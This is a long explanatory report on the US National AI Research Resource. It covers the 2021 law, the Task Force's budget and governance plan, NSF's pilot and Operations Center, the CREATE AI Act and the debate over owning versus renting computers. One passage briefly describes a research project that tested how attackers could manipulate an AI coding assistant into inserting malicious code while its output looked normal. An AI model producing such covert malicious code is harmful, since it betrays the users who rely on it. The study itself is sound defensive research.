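# The US National AI Research Resource: the plan, the pilot and the dispute over who should own the computers

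## The 2020 legislation and the Task Force's $2.6 billion plan

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national service that gives researchers and students in the United States computing, data, software and training for work on artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, has run it since January 2024, at first as a pilot. Supporters argue that the country should jointly pay for some of the computers AI research needs, because a single university often cannot afford them. The dispute is over whether the government should buy machines and keep them in public hands or arrange time on machines owned by others, including the companies whose lead over universities prompted the programme. Congress ordered a plan in a law of January 2021. A 12-member Task Force delivered one two years later and put the cost at $2.6 billion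 over six years.

### Why universities fell behind

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which store what they learn in adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a computer feeds it an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats the process over a very large amount of text or images. The computation required grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Bigger networks usually get more data, so the cost rises faster than the number of parameters. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) gives estimated training costs of about $50,000 for a language model with 110 million parameters and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion, which is roughly 32 times the cost for 14 times the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared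 in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

The work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of them, connected by a fast network so they can exchange updates. A job that takes a thousand GPUs a month would take a single GPU more than 80 years, even if the model fitted in its memory.

A company can spread the cost of computing over products that earn money, while a university group depends on grants. Google spent nearly $1.5 million on computing to train one chatbot, Meena, according to John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li's *National AI Research Resource* (Stanford HAI, 2020). Companies and government agencies also held most of the large data collections, which widened the gap. The Task Force found growing interest in AI research, with the share of new computer science doctorates in North America specialising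 in AI rising from 19 to 25 percent between 2019 and 2020. It also blamed the shortage of computing for a "brain drain" from universities to a few rich companies, though higher salaries would also draw researchers away.

### From a "National Research Cloud" to section 5106

Etchemendy and Li directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and in a March 2020 article they called on the government to set up a "National Research Cloud". It would give academics affordable computing and secure access to government data, such as Medicare records. They had already recruited the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress, but held it back when the pandemic arrived. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, Etchemendy said that somebody at a college in a state like Kansas had no way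 to do this kind of AI research.

Stanford first asked for a task force, and members of Congress took that up within about ten weeks. In June 2020 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, sponsored a Senate bill. Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the House version, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, on 4 June. The House bill's name for the project replaced "cloud" with "resource", which doesn't specify a kind of computer.

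Congress added the proposal to the annual defence act, which became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. Section 5106 follows the House bill closely but gives the Task Force twelve months instead of six for an interim report, and a further six instead of three for the final one. Congress also dropped two defence and intelligence research agencies from the list of bodies to consult and added civil and disability rights organisations.

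The act required a plan for the "ownership and administration" of the NAIRR, but Congress never told the Task Force who should own the computers. The definition now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code describes ownership as "responsibility and accountability for the implementation, deployment, and ongoing development" of the resource, together with providing staff support. An agency could "own" the NAIRR in this sense even if every server in it belonged to Amazon or the University of Texas. The definition was not a late compromise, since the House bill already contained nearly the same one.

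### Three ways to supply a research computer

The federal government can own the machine. It usually does so at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore, although a contractor generally runs the site.

NSF instead usually makes an award to a university, which buys a supercomputer, houses it and runs it for researchers across the country. The Texas Advanced Computing Center and the San Diego Supercomputer Center both work this way. The federal government pays for the machine but does not normally own it. Under the general federal rules for grants, the recipient takes title to equipment at purchase, but must use it for the funded project for as long as the project needs it and follow federal rules when disposing of it. The Texas and San Diego centres belong to state universities, so their machines are still publicly owned. A private university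 that won the same award would also hold title, and its machine would be publicly funded but privately owned.

Researchers can also use a commercial cloud, where a company owns the machines and customers reach them over the internet. Universities and agencies rent the time or receive it as a gift, often as cloud credits, which are prepaid or donated allowances. Federal science agencies were arranging cloud access before the NAIRR existed. The National Institutes of Health's STRIDES programme gave researchers access to Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, and NSF's CloudBank was a portal to those three and IBM's.

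In the later argument, public ownership means that the government, or a public institution on its behalf, owns machines bought with public money. Brokered access means that the programme finds, funds or accepts time on machines that other organisations own. The two overlap more than people in the debate sometimes acknowledge. For example, a NAIRR that pays a state university for time on a publicly funded supercomputer is doing both.

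### Who wrote the plan

The law split the Task Force's seats evenly between government, universities and private organisations. Its members included people with direct experience of all three ways of supplying computers. Dan Stanzione ran the Texas centre, and Michael Norman had directed the one in San Diego. Frederick Streitz came from Lawrence Livermore, and ITPro's *US creates AI data-sharing task force* listed him under the Department of Energy. Andrew Moore ran Google Cloud's AI business. Fei-Fei Li, who had helped start the campaign, was also a member. The co-chairs came from NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

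The Task Force began work in mid-2021 and held eleven public meetings. At the August 2021 session on ownership and governance, it heard from NSF, Oak Ridge and the university computing centres of Michigan, Illinois and San Diego. No cloud company spoke on that panel, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle sent written comments when it asked for public advice.

Members approved the final report on 13 January 2023. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* reported that "a majority" voted for it, without saying who did not or why.

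### How the NAIRR would run

The Task Force considered putting the whole resource inside one agency. That would have made authority clear, but members feared the agency would serve its own mission and neglect researchers funded elsewhere. They instead borrowed from how the United States manages synchrotrons and neutron sources, large physics facilities where one agency looks after the core and others pay for the experimental stations around it.

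NSF would be the "administrative home", the agency that looks after the core. The Task Force recommended it "by majority opinion", citing its ties to computer scientists and its long experience of funding shared computing. The choice was therefore not unanimous, but the final report names neither the dissenters nor the agency they preferred. The White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022), which covers the October discussion of the question, lists the qualities of an ideal home but no candidates. The alternative was perhaps the Department of Energy, which has the largest government machines, but that is only a guess.

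A Steering Committee chaired by the White House's National AI Initiative Office would sit above NSF. Its members would be deputy or assistant secretaries from the agencies with a stake in AI research. The committee, not NSF, would set the direction and choose which computers to include. An office of eight to ten federal staff at NSF would carry out its decisions. The May 2022 interim report had also proposed a board of directors, but the Task Force later dropped the idea because it feared that two overseers would issue conflicting orders.

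Daily work would fall to an Operating Entity, a non-governmental body that might be a new organisation or a consortium of existing ones. It would build the web portal, write the rules, help users and share out computing time. Resource providers (universities, national laboratories and companies) would supply computing, data or training under contract, so the Operating Entity would not run all of the hardware itself.

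If the Department of Energy wanted to add a machine, Congress would appropriate money to the department directly, since each agency was to pay for its own contributions. The department would join a common call for proposals, and the Steering Committee would choose a provider to install the machine and connect it to the portal. A professor could then get time on it through a grant from a participating agency or by applying to the Operating Entity. Staff would answer a request worth about $1,000, enough for one class for a semester, within two weeks. Expert panels would review bigger projects at quarterly meetings.

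The arrangement depended on several agencies asking Congress for money at the same time, and on Congress funding all of them. If only NSF received its share, the Operating Entity would have few resources to manage.

The plan left open who would own the computers. A provider could expand an existing centre, buy a new facility for AI, or sell dedicated time on a commercial cloud, and the balance between these would depend on who won the competitions. According to Nextgov, the Task Force expected third-party providers to own most of the resources. The NAIRR was therefore designed to broker access to other organisations' computers, though it could put large sums into publicly owned machines. A 2021 white paper by Stanford researchers had already set out the choice between buying and renting.

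The plan also divided the system by the sensitivity of the data. NAIRR-Open would work like existing academic computing networks, with a single login and few barriers. NAIRR-Secure would hold data such as health records and confidential government statistics in closed enclaves, under a specialised provider with extra monitoring duties. The Task Force expected to launch with open data only, because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer.

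### Four phases and a pilot

In the first phase, which would last a year, Congress would fund the NAIRR and the government would then choose the Operating Entity. The entity would next hire staff, write its policies and help recruit providers. It would open a basic service nine months after its selection, or 21 months after the start, and reach steady operation by the fourth year.

Because nearly two years is a long wait in AI, the Task Force also suggested a pilot that could begin almost at once. NSF's programme office could give extra money to existing computing centres and invite AI researchers to apply for time on them. The pilot would wind down as the full system came into service. The Task Force gave the idea less than half a page, but NSF went on to build it.

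### The budget

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375m | $375m | $2,250m |
| Operating Entity | $70m | $60m | $370m |
| Outside evaluation | $5m | $5m | $30m |
| Total | $450m | $440m | $2,650m |

The Task Force rounded the total to $2.6 billion. Its draft bill would have authorised $440 million a year for six years, or $2.64 billion. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

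The NAIRR Task Force based its estimate of the providers' share on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted because researchers had requested more computing time than was available. Meeting that demand would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. The Task Force then allowed for growth in the field and added the cost of data, software and training.

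Every two years, the agencies would commit $750 million to a new round of at least six providers, each serving for up to six years. Once three rounds were running, at least 18 providers would be in service, and a third of the system would be due for replacement every two years. Because chips age quickly, a single large purchase would have left researchers with old ones in the later years.

No award could exceed $200 million, with $90 million to buy equipment and $110 million to run it. The split follows from a rule of thumb that a year's operation should cost no more than 20 percent of the purchase price, which comes to $108 million over six years. In the same proportions, about $1 billion of the total $2.25 billion would go to hardware. Electricity, staff and maintenance would take most of the rest.

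### How much computing

The Task Force measured capacity in node-hours, where one node-hour is an hour's use of one server with four GPUs. It wanted 48 to 60 million node-hours when the NAIRR opened, because 50,000 users at 1,000 node-hours each would need 50 million. The figures appear to be annual, which would mean about 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running continuously. The number of users is a judgement within a very wide range. An analysis for the Task Force found 14,619 researchers at US institutions with five or more AI-related publications between 2016 and 2021, and 404,858 with at least one.

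If the same machines served 25,000 users instead of 50,000, the remaining hours would let up to 40 teams a year work at the scale of GPT-3. Each team would get about 600,000 node-hours, the equivalent of 70 servers running for a year.

Capacity would later triple to between 140 and 180 million node-hours, enough for 150,000 users. The Task Force put the tripling near the end of the second year, which conflicts with its own purchasing schedule. Under that schedule, the first round of awards would fund a third of the final capacity, and the last third would arrive four years after the first. At the historical cost of $53 million per thousand users, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people over six years, so cheaper computing from newer chips would have to make up most of the shortfall.

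Training one very large model, unlike serving many users, requires thousands of GPUs in one place on one fast network. The Task Force therefore wanted at least one supercomputer able to train models with a trillion parameters. Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had both built larger models in 2021, but those models used only a fraction of their parameters on any given input, so parameter count is a loose guide to the size of machine required. The NAIRR could borrow an existing supercomputer or buy a new one. If it bought one through the ordinary provider awards, the hardware could cost no more than about $90 million.

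## The pilot, the Operations Center and the CREATE AI Act

Congress did not fund the Task Force's plan. Members of both chambers introduced a bill to create the NAIRR in July 2023, but President Biden acted first. His Executive Order 14110 on AI, signed in October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF opened it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* presents the pilot as a proof of concept that would attract funding for a full NAIRR.

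An executive order cannot appropriate money, so NSF built the pilot from supercomputers it already funded, help from other agencies, and gifts.

### Applying for time

Researchers apply for computing and must already have funding for the research itself. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot accepts US-based researchers and teachers from universities, non-profits and all levels of government, as well as start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Most machines are open to non-US citizens. Projects must involve AI, and their results must be public.

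The applicant writes up to three pages describing the project, calculating how much computing it needs and showing that the team can start at once. Applicants can request any amount of computing. At least two reviewers read each request in a roughly monthly round. A matching committee with a representative from every resource provider then assigns the approved projects to machines. It can reduce the amount or move a project to a different machine if the first choice is full. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the pilot to hide their requests from the companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to expect a decision within three months and access one to three weeks later.

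An award lasts up to 12 months, twice the limit in the first call of 2024. Newcomers can instead request a start-up award of up to three months on one machine and get an answer within two weeks. Teachers apply through a separate call for courses. Some companies also offer "deep partnerships", in which their staff work with the researchers.

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, reproduce a request that they rate as excellent. The team planned 200 training runs and knew from earlier work that each would take about 500 hours on an A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, so the whole project needed about 100,000 GPU-hours. The team asked for half of that on a Purdue University machine and planned to run the rest on different chips in San Diego. The whole project would occupy 11 GPUs for a year. Under the Task Force's plan, a team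 working at the scale of GPT-3 would have received about 24 times as much computing time.

### Federal machines and company gifts

In January 2026 the federally supported machines in the pilot had about 3,500 GPUs in total, based on Dahan and colleagues' counts for each machine. All were at university computing centres. The University of Illinois's Delta had the most, with 800. The university had another 456 in DeltaAI, and the Texas Advanced Computing Center had 608 in Vista. About 1,360 were H100s or the closely related Grace Hopper chips, which NVIDIA began selling in 2022 and 2023. The others were older or less powerful.

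The Task Force had wanted the equivalent of at least 22,000 GPUs when the NAIRR opened. Even if each H100 or Grace Hopper does the work of two A100s, the federal machines are equivalent to fewer than 5,000 A100s. The NAIRR also gets only part of their time, because NSF allocates hours on some of them through ACCESS, its general programme for academic computing.

Keeping old machines running is cheap compared with buying new ones. Bridges-2, at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), has 80 H100 GPUs and 264 GPUs of a type introduced in 2017. PSC's *Bridges-2* reports that two NSF grants, totaling just under $4 million, will keep the machine running until September 2027.

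The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer and on a collection of experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Summit is no longer among the machines that Dahan and colleagues list. Most other agencies contributed data or expertise. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, offered its 2022 farm census.

Companies and non-profits pledged computing, software and access to their models. These are the main pledges on NSF's list:

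| Contributor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30m, including $24m of computing on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20m in Azure cloud credits, plus access to AI models |
| Datavant | $2.6m in tools and staff time for linking health records privately |
| Vocareum | $2.4m in online notebooks and cloud computing for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1m in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects; up to $250,000 for historically Black and minority-serving colleges |
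| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers on climate-related projects |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards a model for scientific research |

The pledges with a dollar value, including two small ones not in the table, add up to about $57 million. At the rate the Task Force budgeted for resource providers, that would have lasted under two months. Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined after the launch, pledged enough to keep about 114 GPUs running for a year.

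New applicants can't always get the resources that donors have pledged. Michael and Middelkoop marked NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon and Google Cloud as "On Pause" in September 2025, and Dahan and colleagues did the same four months later. These were three of the six cloud providers and included the largest donor. Neither presentation gives a reason. NVIDIA's offer may have resumed since then. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a June 2026 summary of an NVIDIA post, describes awards of at least four DGX servers for at least a month, but NVIDIA could equally have made those awards before the pause.

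### Requests, refusals and shares

No public figure shows how many requests the pilot has refused or cut. The closest figures come from Katie Antypas, who directed the NSF office in charge of the NAIRR. Her *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) reports that the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. The other 250 or so, about four in ten, include requests still under review as well as refusals. The 350 include projects that received less than they asked for.

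NSF also has not published how much of the computing came from federal machines and how much from donors. Antypas counted 266 projects with support from agencies and 172 with support from industry, with some projects in both groups. But a project with a few hours on a university server counts the same as one with a month on a company's cluster. She noted that the largest awards came through industry and the Department of Energy, so the donors' share of the computing could be much larger than their share of the projects.

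Demand far exceeded what the federal machines could supply. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot, reports that researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025. If every federally supported GPU on the January 2026 list ran day and night for the NAIRR alone, together they would supply about 30 million GPU-hours a year. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, since asking was free, but they would have had to overstate their needs more than threefold overall for a year of that supply to be enough.

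Universities in the top category for research activity sent 69 percent of the requests, and other universities sent 22 percent. This is partly to be expected, because the first group does most of the country's research, but it suggests that free computing alone will not bring in the colleges with the least computing power. Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, said in GovTech's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* that newcomers often don't know which machine to try.

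### What the pilot has supported

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026, two and a half years after it opened. It had also served more than 6,000 students by its second anniversary. The Task Force planned for 50,000 users at the start. A team can contain many users, so the number of teams is hard to compare with that figure, but the pilot is plainly several times smaller than the plan.

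One project is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which supports research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Companies that sell access to their models usually return only the answer. The Northeastern team runs openly released models on shared machines, including DeltaAI, and lets outside researchers read and change the intermediate values while a model is running. For example, a researcher might suppress one internal signal and see whether the answer changes. Few university groups could do this on their own with the largest open models, because running one takes several servers.

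NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes another project, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, where researchers built a system called MalInstructCoder. They used it to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal. They found that attackers could target the assistant itself instead of the software it writes. NCSA (2024), the centre that runs DeltaAI, reports that a University of Utah group used the machine to test whether language models stay accurate and reliable after being compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

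The evidence that the pilot made such work possible comes mostly from NSF and the people who received computing time. Feng Liu of the Stevens Institute of Technology told GovTech that the time needed to train a model for epilepsy research fell from a few weeks to a few days, which helped his group finish a paper. NSF hasn't published a comparison with applicants it turned down, so it is unclear how much of the research would have happened without the pilot.

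### A new administration keeps the NAIRR

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the pilot continued. Little of it depended on the order, because NSF was paying for its part through existing programmes and the donors had made their pledges to NSF.

The priorities did change. At the launch, NSF favoured safe and trustworthy AI, health care, and environmental and infrastructure sustainability. By September 2025 the list of focus areas no longer mentioned the environment and put more emphasis on automation and faster scientific discovery, though it still included research on interpretability, security and trust. NSF also began cancelling large numbers of research grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.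 A researcher could therefore have free computing but lose the grant that paid the people using it.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed the NAIRR and called for a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it. NSF invited bids for an Operations Center on 2 September 2025. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF kept it open while choosing a winner.

### An Operations Center without computers

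On 1 September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein, director of the San Diego center, leads the Operations Center. The staff will build a single web portal, support and train users, coordinate the resource providers and gradually take over the pilot's work. NSF will review their performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years.

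NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the Operations Center from using its award to acquire or operate the hardware that researchers use, or to run competitions that select and fund resources. This role is close to that of the Task Force's Operating Entity. But the Task Force's plan also included $375 million a year for providers, and the Operations Center comes with no such fund.

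The award averages $7 million a year, about 12 percent of the $60 million that the Task Force wanted for annual operations. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the cut, because NSF still pays other teams to run parts of the pilot, such as reviewing requests, and the Operations Center only has to plan how to take over that work. The center also supports far fewer users and providers than the Task Force planned for. Even so, the staff funded by this award could not run the service that the Task Force designed.

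NSF's wider budget leaves little room to make up the difference. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office that oversees the NAIRR spent $249 million on all its programmes, including networks, software and other academic computing (NSF, 2026). The Task Force had asked for $440 million a year for the NAIRR alone.

NSF is still paying for large publicly owned computers, but not through the NAIRR. The Texas centre is building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which will include the largest supercomputer at any US university. Its funding totals about $457 million and comes from a separate account for major construction. Its first phase is Vista, which has more H100 and Grace Hopper chips than any other federally supported machine in the pilot. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre and sat on the Task Force, expects the finished facility to provide computing that NAIRR users will need. NSF's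 general purchases for academic computing may therefore add more to the NAIRR's capacity than anything in the NAIRR's own budget.

### Regional hubs

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) sets out plans for about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million, each lasting five years, with no more than one in any state or region. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

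None of this money can pay for computing either. Each hub is a group of universities, usually with state governments, companies or charities, and the group must fund all of its own machines or cloud services. NSF pays for the technical staff who run them and help researchers, and for training teachers. Applicants have to show that they already have the computing or are acquiring it, and that it will last the full five years.

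Under the hubs programme, each region therefore chooses between public ownership and brokered access. One state might buy a supercomputer for its public university while another rents computing from Amazon. The programme could bring in a lot of new computing if NSF's offer persuades states and donors to pay. It will probably help regions least where nobody has the money, although NSF accepts applications for planning grants from groups that need more time.

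### The CREATE AI Act

The Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act would make the NAIRR permanent if Congress passed it. The first version, from July 2023, expired with that Congress in January 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the House as H.R. 2385 in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) describes the two versions as similar apart from one new section.

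The 2025 text kept much of the Task Force's structure. PolicySoup's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* describes a steering subcommittee under the White House science office, a programme office at NSF and a non-governmental Operating Entity. In June 2026 the House science committee replaced the 2025 text with a looser one and approved it by 29 votes to 0. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker had introduced their own version, S. 4441, on 29 April.

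The two 2026 texts differ mainly in how firmly they bind NSF. Under the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), NSF would have to establish the NAIRR within a year and set up an office to oversee it. That office could hand daily work to one or more outside organisations. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the draft that the committee amended before its vote, would create the NAIRR only if NSF's director judged the pilot successful, and sets no deadline. It would also drop the White House-led subcommittee and have NSF work with an existing interagency committee. It identifies the pilot by citing Biden's revoked order.

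Both texts would admit researchers, teachers and students at US universities and non-profits, along with federal agencies, federally funded research centres and small businesses that have received federal money. The Senate bill would exclude anyone who works for a listed foreign government, and the House draft would exclude organisations that operate in a "foreign country of concern". Both would let NSF charge fees, as long as some access stayed free. In the House draft, users could pay the cost of computing beyond their free or subsidised share.

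Each version of the bill lists "computational resources" alongside data, software, models, testbeds and educational materials, without requiring a particular mix of supercomputers and cloud services. Each would allow in-kind donations, and the House draft would also require NSF's director to seek partnerships that bring them in.

Unlike the Task Force's draft bill, neither text authorises a sum of money. Under the House draft, other agencies could contribute resources or funding "as practicable and appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

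The texts also don't settle who should own the computers. Both describe the NAIRR as connecting researchers to resources that federal agencies, state governments or non-governmental bodies provide. That wording best fits brokered access, but an agency could still buy a supercomputer and provide time on it. NSF could also buy or rent new resources, or accept them as gifts, under its power to manage their "acquisition". Without a budget for purchases, though, NSF would have to rely on machines that other programmes, states or companies had already paid for.

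By early December 2026 neither chamber had passed a version of the CREATE AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB2385* records no action on the House bill after the committee vote of 25 June, and BillTrack50's *US S4441* shows the Senate bill still in committee, with Jon Husted and Chuck Schumer as additional sponsors. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

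## The arguments for brokered access, for public ownership and against both

The argument over who should own the computers began before the CREATE AI Act. In 2021, while the Task Force was gathering advice, some people urged it to arrange time on other organisations' machines, and others wanted at least some machines built for the NAIRR itself. Two research groups thought the government should not build a shared computing resource at all.

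### Brokered access

The Task Force wanted many providers partly because researchers' needs range from running class exercises to training a large model, and partly so that some of the chips would always be new.

Those reasons apply to both public and private machines. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford white paper by Ho, King and colleagues (2021), is the fullest source on the advantages of commercial clouds. It describes the choice as "make or buy". A programme that buys can start quickly, because the data centres already exist and many researchers know the software. It pays only for the hours that researchers use, whereas an owned supercomputer costs nearly as much idle as busy. The companies maintain and replace the hardware, and some offer AI chips that nobody else has. The government could also renegotiate every few years and switch companies if it found a better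 offer.

The government's bargaining power has limits. It would probably get the largest discount by giving all its business to one company, but researchers would then be unable to choose between clouds. A researcher who has built a project around one company's tools may also need a long time to switch, even if a rival charges less. Ho and colleagues also warned that a GPU shortage could limit cloud providers in the short run.

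The companies made proposals in comments to the Task Force, which published all 84 responses it received. In its response to the NAIRR Task Force's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), Google asked for a platform that would connect researchers to several commercial clouds. It opposed building a new government or university cloud, arguing that this would need a huge investment and still lack the security and energy efficiency that existing companies get from their size. Google proposed federal funding of at least $500 million a year, somewhat more than the Task Force later requested. About 30 percent of the computing would go to very large projects. Google expected the platform to support a handful of these each year, along with thousands of smaller ones.

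Amazon and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each recommended the kind of computing they sell. Amazon offered its services as the "backbone" of the NAIRR and advised starting with small trials. It also suggested that companies could contribute cloud credits, as several later did in the pilot. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers for national laboratories, recommended expanding those laboratories and the existing university centres, noting that their programmes already had far more demand than they could meet.

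Hewlett Packard Enterprise also proposed brokered access, but mostly to publicly owned machines. The consulting firm Accenture doubted that computing was the most urgent need. It thought the national laboratories had made good progress on computing, and it wanted the NAIRR to concentrate on data.

Critics of the commercial version worry that researchers would come to depend on a few companies. The companies answered that the NAIRR would use several clouds. In FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud said that none of the large AI companies thought one of them should be the sole provider. IBM proposed a "federated, hybrid cloud", a mix of commercial clouds and institutions' own machines.

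Google also suggested that researchers put their programs in containers, packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run, so they could move them between clouds. It acknowledged that containers alone aren't enough for many AI services, and asked the NAIRR to support several companies' AI software directly. Using several suppliers would protect researchers if one raised its prices or withdrew, but it would do little for anyone who objects to depending on the large cloud companies as a group.

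### A trial of public ownership

Ho and colleagues also made a case for owning machines. Buying hardware costs less than renting it by the hour if researchers keep it busy nearly all the time. A public operator also has more control. If a cloud company withdraws software that a project relies on, the researchers have to rebuild their work, while a public centre could keep the old version running. The government has plenty of experience acquiring such machines, since the Departments of Energy and Defense hire companies to build new supercomputers every few years.

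The drawbacks of building a public facility were mostly practical. Construction would take about two years after the bidding, and the project could run late or over budget. Ho and colleagues were also unsure whether the facility could make its software as easy to use as that of the commercial clouds AI researchers already knew.

One proposal was to use both commercial clouds and public computers. At first, the government would pay for time on commercial clouds by expanding CloudBank, NSF's existing cloud portal. It would also fund a trial public facility, which a contractor or university would build. Its operators would run it much like Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the trial would show whether they could offer researchers a service comparable to the commercial clouds. The results would guide the long-term choice between public and private machines. Even a mostly public NAIRR would need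 extra capacity at busy times, which it could rent.

In their plan for public ownership, Ho and colleagues proposed that a public-private partnership hold the computers and data in the long term, with technology companies represented among its governors.

John Etchemendy, who had launched the campaign for the NAIRR with Fei-Fei Li, opposed building a supercomputer centre. He told *Science* that it would be "a huge mistake" because the facility would be obsolete within a few years. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) quoted his remarks in their comments to the Task Force. To address obsolescence, Ho and colleagues proposed buying machines gradually, so that some would always be new. The Task Force later planned its purchases the same way. Older chips also stay useful for smaller jobs.

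NSF carried out something close to the first half of the Stanford plan, except that most of the cloud time was donated instead of bought. It has not built the trial facility. The pilot's university machines provide some evidence about publicly funded computing, but NSF bought them for general academic use, not to test whether the NAIRR should own its computers.

### "Public AI"

Some advocates want public ownership on a much larger scale. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, call for the government to own and operate parts of the AI supply chain, including cloud computing, data and model development. They also want private AI companies to be regulated like public utilities. Utility law often requires companies, such as railways and electricity suppliers, to serve all customers on fair terms.

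Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor who directs the university's Policy Accelerator, and Alex Pascal, a Harvard fellow, argue for public computing and utility rules. As the policy centre's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises their reasoning, these measures would increase competition and innovation and help prevent abuses of power and conflicts of interest. They would also benefit national security because the government would have its own AI instead of relying entirely on companies with other customers and shareholders to satisfy. The centre also published a proposal by Joel Dodge to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to acquire a public cloud without waiting for new legislation.

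Advocates of public AI want an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the NAIRR offers very little of this. It lends computing to researchers and doesn't train models for the government or the public. It also places no rules on the three companies. Even if NSF owned every server in the NAIRR, those companies would have the same paying customers as before. A research programme of the size the Task Force proposed would only begin to provide the alternative that advocates want.

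The main practical objection is that the government may not be able to keep up. Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* that papers like Sitaraman and Pascal's are written from the government's point of view and rely on ideas that are already six months out of date, a long time in the AI industry. The Harvard Ash Center, where Pascal works, wants the government to recruit and train more technical staff so that it can outsource less. That would be expensive, because the government would be competing with AI companies for the same people. The national laboratories have run some of the world's fastest computers for decades, but the government has much less experience of running a cloud that many kinds of customers can use at any hour.

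*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine cases, including Britain, India, Japan and Canada, and sorts public programmes into four types: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. The US pilot seems to combine the first two, since it connects public centres and relies on companies. Sitaraman and Parek see trade-offs in all four types, including how much skill each demands of the government and how dependent on companies each leaves it.

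Not everyone who uses the term "public AI" wants the government to own computers. A Mozilla paper, which the Economic Security Project promoted alongside Sitaraman and Pascal's, applies the term to a wider range of projects that serve the public. Its suggestions include collecting voice data in more languages and supporting start-ups.

By 2026 some groups on the left worried more about what the government was already doing for the AI industry. Data & Society (2026) argued that the Trump administration was intervening heavily in the market to support AI companies, and called for new public tools to "reconfigure the tech sector". The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) described a "corporate takeover of state capacity" in place of public control. If these groups are right, public ownership alone would not be enough, because the industry could still influence how the government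 used its computers.

### The case against both

AI Now, then part of New York University, and Data & Society both study the social effects of technology. In October 2021 they urged the Task Force to recommend against shared computing infrastructure and to look for other ways to support AI research.

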